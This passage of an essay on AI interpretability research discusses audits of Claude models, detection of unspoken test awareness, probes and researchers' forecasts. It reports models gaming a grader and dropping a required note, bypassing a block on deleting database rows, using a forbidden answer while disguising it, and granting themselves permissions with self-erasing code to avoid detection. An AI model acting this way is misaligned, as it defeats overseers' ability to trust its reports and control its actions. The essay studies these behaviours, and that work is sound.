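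Here the training data provided an independent check. A search for English prompts with answers in other languages would have found the same examples, but the idea of looking for them came from the descriptions. The fault was also an accident that the model had no reason to hide, so the case is not evidence that the method would expose a deceptive model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on the model with a planted goal from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. AI auditors given these descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed without seeing the training data that the human teams had relied on.

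### The audit of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a large-scale use of the same method. Behavioural monitors picked out worrying transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model. A Claude-based investigator then read descriptions of the activations and looked for thoughts that conflicted with the written reasoning or did not appear in it. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the results. Because behavioural monitors chose the transcripts, this audit could explain suspicious behaviour but was not designed to find a model that behaved perfectly while hiding a goal.

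In one task, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its written reasoning, the model planned to include both charges and note the overlap. Its final report included both charges without the note. At that point, the descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader.

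A black-box monitor could have noticed the missing note by comparing the reasoning with the report. It would not have found the apparent motive, which matters because a model that works for an imagined grader may cut corners wherever it expects nobody to check. But the descriptions can be wrong, so this motive is a hypothesis to test. In another example, the model bypassed a block on deleting database rows and didn't ask the user first. The descriptions suggested that it believed the user had already approved, which would make the action a mistake about permission rather than deliberate disobedience.

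Claude's involvement in almost every step of the Opus 5 audit is a weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic report, warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. If Claude models tend to see graders where there are none, the model that writes the descriptions and the one that investigates them might both make that mistake.

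Outsiders have not had the access needed to repeat the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of the method for several open models, so others can test how often its output contains fabrications, but they can't use those versions to check Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 5.

### Awareness of tests that a model doesn't mention

Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness was relatively easy to notice because the model's score suddenly became perfect. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for unstated awareness. It took simulated conversations designed to test the model's behaviour, removed those that openly mentioned testing, and applied a similar activation-describing tool to the rest. Of the model's turns, 83.0 per cent had no sign of awareness, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent had clear signs. In most of the turns with clear signs, the model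 had not said that it suspected a test.

For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its employees' ordinary coding sessions. Only seven, or roughly 0.3 per cent, showed signs of unspoken awareness. The low rate suggests the tool was detecting something real. However, the coding sessions were less dramatic than the tests, and the tool might raise more false alarms in real conversations with high stakes. A linear probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so the 7.6 per cent is a rough estimate at best.

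Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their method detected less awareness in test conversations rewritten to be more realistic. This is expected if the method measures awareness, but also if it only reacts to artificial-looking text.

Anthropic then steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from the concepts of being in a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. To check for side effects, it also steered the model with directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

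Steering against the test-related concepts made the model more willing to help with misuse but had only small effects on deception. Even after steering, no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the overall rate of misbehaviour was lower than that of the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. This is mildly reassuring, but no one can confirm that the steering removed the model's awareness of being tested rather than weakening it.

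The UK's AI Security Institute used black-box tests on a pre-release version of Opus 5, with new methods to make them more realistic. The model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8 per cent of one set of trials and 2.8 per cent of another. But when asked to tell real deployment data from a synthetic copy, it was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the older Opus 4.7. Spotting a test when asked is different from doing so unprompted, but the institute still said it could not be confident that good results on its tests reflected how the model would behave in deployment. This supports the DeepMind team's view that realism alone will not be enough for long.

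### If written reasoning becomes less informative

Reading a model's written reasoning is the main black-box alternative to studying its internals. It solved the Gemini case, and it exposed one of the worst episodes in the audit of Mythos Preview. An early version of that model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database it had been told not to read. It used the answer but gave a wider margin of error than it needed to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were also active, but the written reasoning was enough to reveal both.

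A second cover-up was less obvious. The model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. It wrote that erasing the code would keep later comparisons of the files clean, which was plausible. But the description of its activations called the step a "cleanup to avoid detection". If that description was accurate, the model had an intention that it hid in its written explanation but that could be detected in its activations. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

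The DeepMind team calls written reasoning surprisingly helpful, especially for complex tasks, but fragile. Developers who reward reasoning that looks good might accidentally train a model to hide its actual reasoning. Future models might also reason in vectors instead of words, so people would have no written reasoning to read.

The evidence from current models does not point to a steady decline in how informative their reasoning is. In the UK institute's tests of whether models would continue sabotaging safety research, the reasoning conflicted with the output in 5.0 per cent of cases for Mythos Preview, 15.6 per cent for Mythos 5 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 5, the newest of the three. A company therefore can't assume that its next model's reasoning will be as informative as the last one's, since it could be more or less so.

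The low-returns claim depends on how informative a model's reasoning is. Suppose people who read the reasoning catch 90 of 100 harmful acts, and a white-box monitor catches half of those they miss, adding 5. If the reasoning becomes less informative and readers catch only 40, the same monitor adds 30, six times as many, without having improved. Interpretability is then more useful compared with reading the reasoning, but the overall situation is worse because 30 harmful acts escape both checks instead of 5.

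Losing written reasoning could also make interpretability harder to test, because researchers would have fewer ways to find out whether a probe or a description was right. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to establish what their models believed before they tested lie detectors on them.

### Probes for everyday monitoring

Linear probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so they need little enough compute to monitor it constantly. If a model performs 100 billion multiplications per token, a probe that reads 8,000 activations adds less than a ten-millionth to the work. The DeepMind team proposes probes as a first layer of monitoring, followed by slower, more compute-intensive checks of whatever they flag.

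The team cites work by Cunningham and colleagues in which monitors based on model internals did well at detecting misuse of frontier models. Misuse is easier to train for because people can usually tell whether a request is dangerous by reading it, so they can label as many examples as they need. Deception is much harder to label, as the role-playing tests showed. A company could therefore have probes that catch requests for weapons but no reliable way to check whether its model lies.

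Widespread use of such probes would count against the claim that studying model internals yields little. It would be weaker evidence for mechanistic interpretability in particular, because a probe can work without anyone knowing how the model computes what the probe detects.

The team is more cautious about using model internals to influence training. It thinks these methods would have to work very well before companies changed their training systems to accommodate them, and that they would have to beat simply getting better data.

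### What changed the risk ratings

It is harder to tell whether this research affects release decisions. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5 as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating to low. The reason was greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not a discovery about the models' activations.

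Interpretability findings do reach the people who make these decisions. In its summary of the Mythos 5 assessment, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that they are transgressive. This finding could help developers choose a remedy, since teaching a model the rules will not help much if it already knows them.

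For other questions, Anthropic relied on behaviour. To check whether Opus 5 was deliberately underperforming on dangerous tasks, it had another model read 850 transcripts. That model flagged 18, and Anthropic generally saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept its rating of misalignment risk at low.

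No formula connects the evidence to such a rating, so it is difficult to credit the rating to any one method. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, thezvi calls Anthropic's ratings "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low.

External tests have not filled this gap. The nonprofit METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, but it studied the model's effect on AI research, not its alignment. The UK institute tested Opus 5 for behaviour related to misalignment, using the model's outputs and written reasoning. These tests are useful checks on the company's overall conclusions, but they can't confirm that a feature labelled "guilt" represents guilt.

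### Useful results from partial explanations

The Sonnet 4.5 case is the best evidence here against the low-returns claim. Anthropic's alignment tests had stopped working on a model it was about to release, and better tests were hard to write, but work on the model's internals partly repaired the existing ones. Tracing Opus 4.6's language switching to faulty training data is a smaller but better-confirmed example.

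Critics of mechanistic interpretability could accept both the steering vector and the activation descriptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott already favour reading and altering broad patterns of activity, which is close to what the steering vector did, and Anthropic classes its activation descriptions as a non-mechanistic technique. The sparse autoencoder features used on Mythos Preview are stronger evidence against the critics' view, because they came out of the ambitious research programme. Anthropic could test whether those features were worth the effort by running a text-only monitor on the same training transcripts and counting the serious problems that each method found and the other missed.

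None of the cases refutes the infeasibility claim, because none of the researchers explained more than a small part of a model. The vector for Sonnet 4.5 isolated one concept but did not show how the model recognises a test or decides how to respond. The work on Mythos Preview gives the skeptics some support. A complete account would have to explain why strengthening and weakening the same feature both stopped the model from searching for credentials, and why a feature's effects changed during training. Researchers would then have to do the same for millions of other features, and possibly start again with the next version of the model.

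## How researchers revised their forecasts and what they expect instead

In 2025 several people who had spent years on mechanistic interpretability lowered their expectations of it. Their judgement is useful evidence because they have seen unpublished failures as well as published results. But they often react to the same few experiments, and some work for companies that benefit from optimism. Most of their forecasts are too vague to prove wrong, so the few specific ones deserve the most attention.

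### Nanda's change of mind

Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". When he entered the field four or five years earlier, he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable. Olah's work on image models, and his own later explanation of a network that does modular addition, made him think researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. He never thought this was likely, but he thought the chance was high enough to be worth trying. He now says this ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well".

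In the 2023 dialogue with Greenblatt and Shlegeris, he was already pessimistic about listing every feature in a model, though he defended a lower standard of explanation than theirs. Shlegeris had less to revise, because Redwood Research gave up interpretability within months of its causal scrubbing results. In May 2025 he wrote that he had been dismayed for several years by the emphasis on interpretability as a safety strategy.

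In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at DeepMind thanks both men, among others, for making the same points earlier. It also thanks Rohin Shah for being right about many of them "well before we were". The early skeptics deserve some credit, although it is usually safe to predict that work on a hard research problem won't succeed soon.

Nanda says he went from seeing a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it is "a medium big deal". Such a change can leave the average benefit about the same. For example, if a 5 per cent chance of a benefit worth 100 becomes an 80 per cent chance of one worth 6, the average falls only from 5 to 4.8, but nobody should now expect the benefit worth 100. Nanda isn't sure that the expected value of joining the field is much lower than he used to think. His revision therefore supports the reliability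 claim much more than the low-returns claim.

Nanda also describes exciting results that later work undercut. One came from a paper by David Bau's research group, which edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed thorough, because the model then gave train directions to Rome for anyone who wanted to visit the tower. But the edit may have left the old fact in place and added a new one strong enough to override it. If a user mentions loving the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answers Rome. The difference between removing a fact and overriding it matters for safety, because a developer who believes that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge may only have suppressed it. Nanda still thinks the paper was good work.

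Something similar happened to one of Nanda's own papers, on how small networks learn a mathematical operation. He started with a hypothesis, found evidence for it and published it. A second paper showed that he had missed several important things, and a third showed that both earlier papers had done so. Nanda thinks he believes the third, but he isn't entirely sure.

He had also hoped that sparse autoencoders would be a game changer. The set his team released for Google's Gemma 2 models took about as much computing power as GPT-3 had, and about 20 million gigabytes of storage. After simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests, he concluded that autoencoders are a fairly useful tool that the field had focused on too much.

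The experience left him much less confident that he can predict which complicated techniques will matter. That is a reason to be cautious about his newer forecasts too, and he seems to agree. He hopes to find within a year or two that at least a few of his current beliefs are false, since otherwise he is probably deluding himself.

Wiblin introduces the interview by saying that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda is less definite in the interview itself. He says that ambitious researchers might produce spectacular results within a year and make him look wrong. He wants a smaller share of the field to pursue the ambitious vision, but still wants some researchers to do so.

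### From one technique to the whole goal

Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that changed direction in the same year, so his revision and the team's are not independent evidence. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and in December it announced that it had also dropped its goal of complete reverse engineering.

The team made the first decision after wrongly predicting that detectors built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar prompts. It has since admitted that in 2024 it "would certainly have predicted" that autoencoders would also make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept, such as being in a test. They gave no advantage when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also mentions a partial exception, in which Nguyen and colleagues found that autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information,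 though not on English-only data.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several technical reasons for the second decision. Features overlap across layers, other components compensate when researchers disable one, and inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use. Models also increasingly act through long series of sampled outputs and tool calls, which makes their algorithms more complicated. Reconstruction error is especially relevant to the infeasibility claim. Larger autoencoders find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so the error isn't just interference between overlapping features, and the team sees no sign of it going away.

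The other reasons are about priorities. Current models do things that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising when they are being tested, so researchers can now study problems that used to be hypothetical. The team also thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive within two to five years, so it especially values work that would be useful by then. Someone who expected AGI in 30 years could accept all the technical points and still choose the ambitious work. The team's decision depends partly on how much time it thinks is left, so it is weaker evidence for the infeasibility claim than it might seem.

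The team can't rule out that ambitious goals would work with time and investment, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do. It says the biggest breakthroughs might come from research with no immediate purpose, but thinks researchers already do more of this than its value justifies because they enjoy it. To the question of whether it is just giving up, the team answers "Maybe?" and says that in a strictly technical sense it is.

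One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a fair warning against judging all research by its expected use, but it doesn't help anyone choose between projects, since most projects with no foreseeable use don't change the world. The team similarly says that the hard part is working out which ideas are great.

### Casper's ten predictions

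Stephen Casper made the most precise forecasts. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, which turned out to be about Claude 3 Sonnet. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces his probabilities, and Casper scored the predictions in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day the paper came out.

| What the paper might include | Casper's probability | Did it? |
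|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99 per cent | Yes |
| Changes in behaviour from strengthening or weakening hand-picked features | 95 per cent | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80 per cent | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an autoencoder that beats standard methods such as LoRA | 20 per cent | No |
| An autoencoder that blocks abilities absent from its own training data | 20 per cent | No |
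| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25 per cent | No |
| Finding and fixing one that was not in that data | 5 per cent | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs, for example by their reconstruction error | 15 per cent | No |
| Making a model more robust by training it while disturbing its features | 10 per cent | No |
| Arbitrary edits that researchers had not chosen to suit the features they found | 5 per cent | No |

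Casper correctly predicted whether each of ten outcomes was more likely than not to happen. His average squared error was about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for guessing 50 per cent every time. This is impressive, but all ten predictions concerned one paper, and he judged for himself whether each had come true. When a reader asked why he didn't count the steering demonstrations as a practical success, Casper replied that the researchers had chosen the edits after seeing which features they had, and had not compared the results with other methods.

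He also gave the paper a score of −0.74. This is the number of forecast results it achieved, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74, which is the sum of his probabilities. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. But if the last seven results were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of them would happen, so the shortfall could be bad luck.

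Casper called the experiments brilliant, but he cited the result in saying he was starting to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability research was better explained as "safety washing" (work that makes a company look responsible) than as practical safety work. The score is weak support for this suspicion. One commenter pointed out that it was important to learn whether the method worked on larger models at all, which was a different aim from Casper's.

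Anthropic's later work on Claude Mythos Preview also came closer to Casper's sixth prediction, because autoencoder features helped the company find problems in training that it then fixed. Casper would still want a comparison with a simpler method, which Anthropic has not published.

He worried partly about the effect on public expectations, and links Anthropic's publicity to a policy memo claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models. A commenter attributes the claim to the investment firm a16z and blames the firm, because Anthropic had been clear that the problem was far from solved. Nanda says expectations can also get too high in a more ordinary way, because people outside a field hear mostly about its successes. Few who enjoyed "Golden Gate Claude" asked whether a written instruction would have had the same effect.

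Traders on the Manifold market, which uses play money, bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items on Casper's list within another year, by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. At one point Manifold showed a 16 per cent chance, with 15 traders. The market's creator presumed that it hadn't happened, invited objections, and resolved the question as "no" on 2 June. The result reveals little about how many items researchers achieved, because any number below eight would have led to a "no".

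### Researchers who stayed hopeful

Some researchers became more optimistic in 2024, before the 2025 comparisons with simpler methods. When the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared, Olah told the *New York Times* that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", while acknowledging many other challenges. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), he wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, before discussing the next five hurdles. Segerie also became more hopeful because of sparse autoencoders. Their optimism now looks somewhat early because sparse autoencoders, which had encouraged them both, turned out to be less useful than many people expected, though the 2025 comparisons don't show that superposition is unsolvable.

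Leo Gao did not lower his forecast after 2025's disappointments. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that people greatly exaggerate when they call ambitious work dead, and he compares two circuits as evidence. A well-known 2022 explanation of a simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,500 channels in total, and did not try to cover the layers of neurons. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

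That is a very large improvement, but the newer circuits come from models his team trained to be easy to interpret. Gao admits this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that researchers could extend the techniques to existing models. For larger models, he hopes each success will make the next one easier, because an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. This is plausible if models of different sizes use similar mechanisms, but the cost of training would also have to fall.

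A supporter who commented under Gao's post doubts that the two sides differ much about how good the current projects are, and sees the disagreement as one about time. This commenter would call a project promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The DeepMind team also wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years, but gives extra weight to the next two to five. Another commenter became less optimistic about getting fairly robust answers from an incomplete explanation because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the model's own answer.

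Nanda told 80,000 Hours that optimists also argue that aiming for full understanding produces useful tools along the way, as it did with sparse autoencoders. He finds this fairly reasonable. Another of their arguments is that a technique that loses to simple probes today might match them in a year and be far better a year later. Nanda calls this position "kind of unfalsifiable", but it is easy to test once it has a date. If someone had made that forecast about sparse autoencoders in July 2025, the first year would now be over, and the published comparisons don't show that autoencoders have caught up at detecting known concepts.

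Goodfire, a start-up that wants to build products with mechanistic interpretability, has a commercial reason to be optimistic. It had recently raised $50 million when Nanda gave his interview. He was baffled that an interpretability company could raise that much without a product, although he respects its chief scientist and thinks such companies have a good chance of finding one. The investment isn't much evidence about safety, because an investor can make money if one company in ten succeeds, and a company can sell a useful tool for adjusting models without being able to show that any model is honest.

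### What the forecasters expect now

Nanda made his most testable prediction in May 2025, in a reply under his post on deceptive AI. A reader had asked whether representation engineering might succeed where mechanistic work had struggled, since a deception probe from Apollo Research seemed to be 95 to 99 per cent accurate. Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence "out of distribution on new generations of models", that is, on newer models and in situations unlike the probes' training examples. He thought 99 per cent might be possible in a well-studied area, on a well-studied model, where researchers know the right answers.

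The prediction needs that qualification because his own team's probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly on unfamiliar prompts. That test used an older model and an area where people can easily label examples. Detecting deception in a new model is much harder, and the evidence from 2026 supports his prediction there, since the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie fell far short of 99 per cent.

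Even if a detector works, Shlegeris is "somewhat skeptical" that anyone could convince other people that a model is deceptive with evidence from its internals. If a model tries to copy itself to another computer, a regulator can read the log and ask for a repeat of the test, but if a feature labelled "deception" becomes active, the regulator has to trust the label and the people who wrote it. Another commenter suggested that some internal evidence could be striking enough, such as internal activity related to advanced bioengineering while a model writes a cake recipe. That might well persuade a developer to investigate, but it would probably take some harmful behaviour to persuade a company to withdraw a profitable model.

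Shlegeris adds that developers might want to use a model safely even when they know it is scheming, and that interpretability doesn't obviously help with this. He is also less hopeful than Nanda about reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks it is reasonably likely that the models people most need to control will reason in a form nobody can read, so his research at Redwood assumes that they can't rely on reading it. Nanda guesses that reading the reasoning will stay valuable for one to three years from July 2025, but not indefinitely, partly because English is inefficient and training may therefore push models towards shorthand. He says the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model was already very abbreviated.

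Hendrycks and Hiscott advise people to plan on mechanistic interpretability failing. This is sensible advice for developers, because relying on a tool that doesn't work could be disastrous, while preparing other safeguards that prove unnecessary mostly wastes money. It is also compatible with Nanda's view that developers need several imperfect safeguards. But it doesn't settle how much to spend on interpretability research, since a developer can plan for the tools to fail and still fund work to improve them.

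There appears to be no published survey of interpretability researchers' probabilities for the three skeptical predictions, and no active prediction market on them. The table therefore relies on people who chose to write or speak publicly, who may have stronger opinions than their colleagues. The most recent dated forecasts in this debate seem to be from 2025. Some of the tests in the third column are stricter than the original statements, which rarely specified what would refute them.

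| Who and when | Expectation | What would refute it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper, May 2024 | Anthropic's next autoencoder paper probably won't beat other methods at a practical task | Such a result in the paper | Correct, by his own scoring |
| Google DeepMind team, before March 2025 | Detectors built from a few autoencoder features will cope better with unfamiliar prompts | An ordinary linear probe doing better | Wrong in the team's own test |
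| Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027 (a goal) | Audits in 2027 that still miss many known problems | Open, but tests with planted problems are far from this |
| Amodei, April 2025 | A reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years | No such check by 2035 | Open |
| Nanda, May 2025 | Probes won't give over 99 per cent confidence in new situations on new models | A probe that does so in a blind test | Holding |
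| Shlegeris, May 2025 | Internal evidence alone is unlikely to convince others that a model is deceptive | A regulator or rival company accepting such evidence | Holding, with no known public case |
| Nanda, July 2025 | Written reasoning stays valuable for one to three more years | Loss of its value before July 2026, or no loss by July 2028 | Past the earlier date and still useful |
| Google DeepMind team, December 2025 | No sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for frontier use | A frontier model built this way | Holding |
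| Gao, December 2025 | Better measures could lead to an interpretable GPT-1 | Nothing, because he gave no date | Not known to have happened |

The skeptics' predictions have been more accurate so far, but mostly on questions that favored them. A year or two is long enough to show that a method hasn't worked yet, but not that ambitious research can't succeed. Amodei's first deadline will be a fairer test of the optimists' predictions.

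### If AI systems do the research

Nanda makes one large exception to his pessimism, for research done by AI rather than humans. He doesn't feel able to predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" would discover, and he thinks something like this is reasonably likely to happen before superintelligence. AI could then, for example, inspect every feature in a sparse autoencoder in detail, which would take people far too long.

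In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives reasons why interpretability might speed up more than other AI research. If AI systems make coding and thinking abundant, computing power will be scarce, and interpretability needs relatively little of it because researchers don't have to train new language models. AI coding assistants are also better at writing small new programs than at working in companies' huge shared codebases for training frontier models. His latest group of trainees was notably more productive than earlier ones, which he tentatively attributes to language models, though the trainees may just have been a good group.

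The main danger is that a misaligned AI could sabotage the research. Nanda thinks interpretability is only moderately protected against this, because the work includes experiments that people can check but also requires judgement. He also thinks using advanced AI systems to oversee and control other AIs should probably take priority over using them for interpretability.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude models took part in almost every step of Anthropic's audit of Opus 5, but the AI agent in AuditBench sometimes had the right evidence about a hidden behaviour and failed to use it.

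A commenter under Nanda's post suggested that many AI systems working as researchers might understand a model well enough to build a second one entirely from parts they could explain. This would be the strongest possible answer to the infeasibility claim if people could also follow the explanation. Otherwise, people would have to trust the AI systems' understanding.
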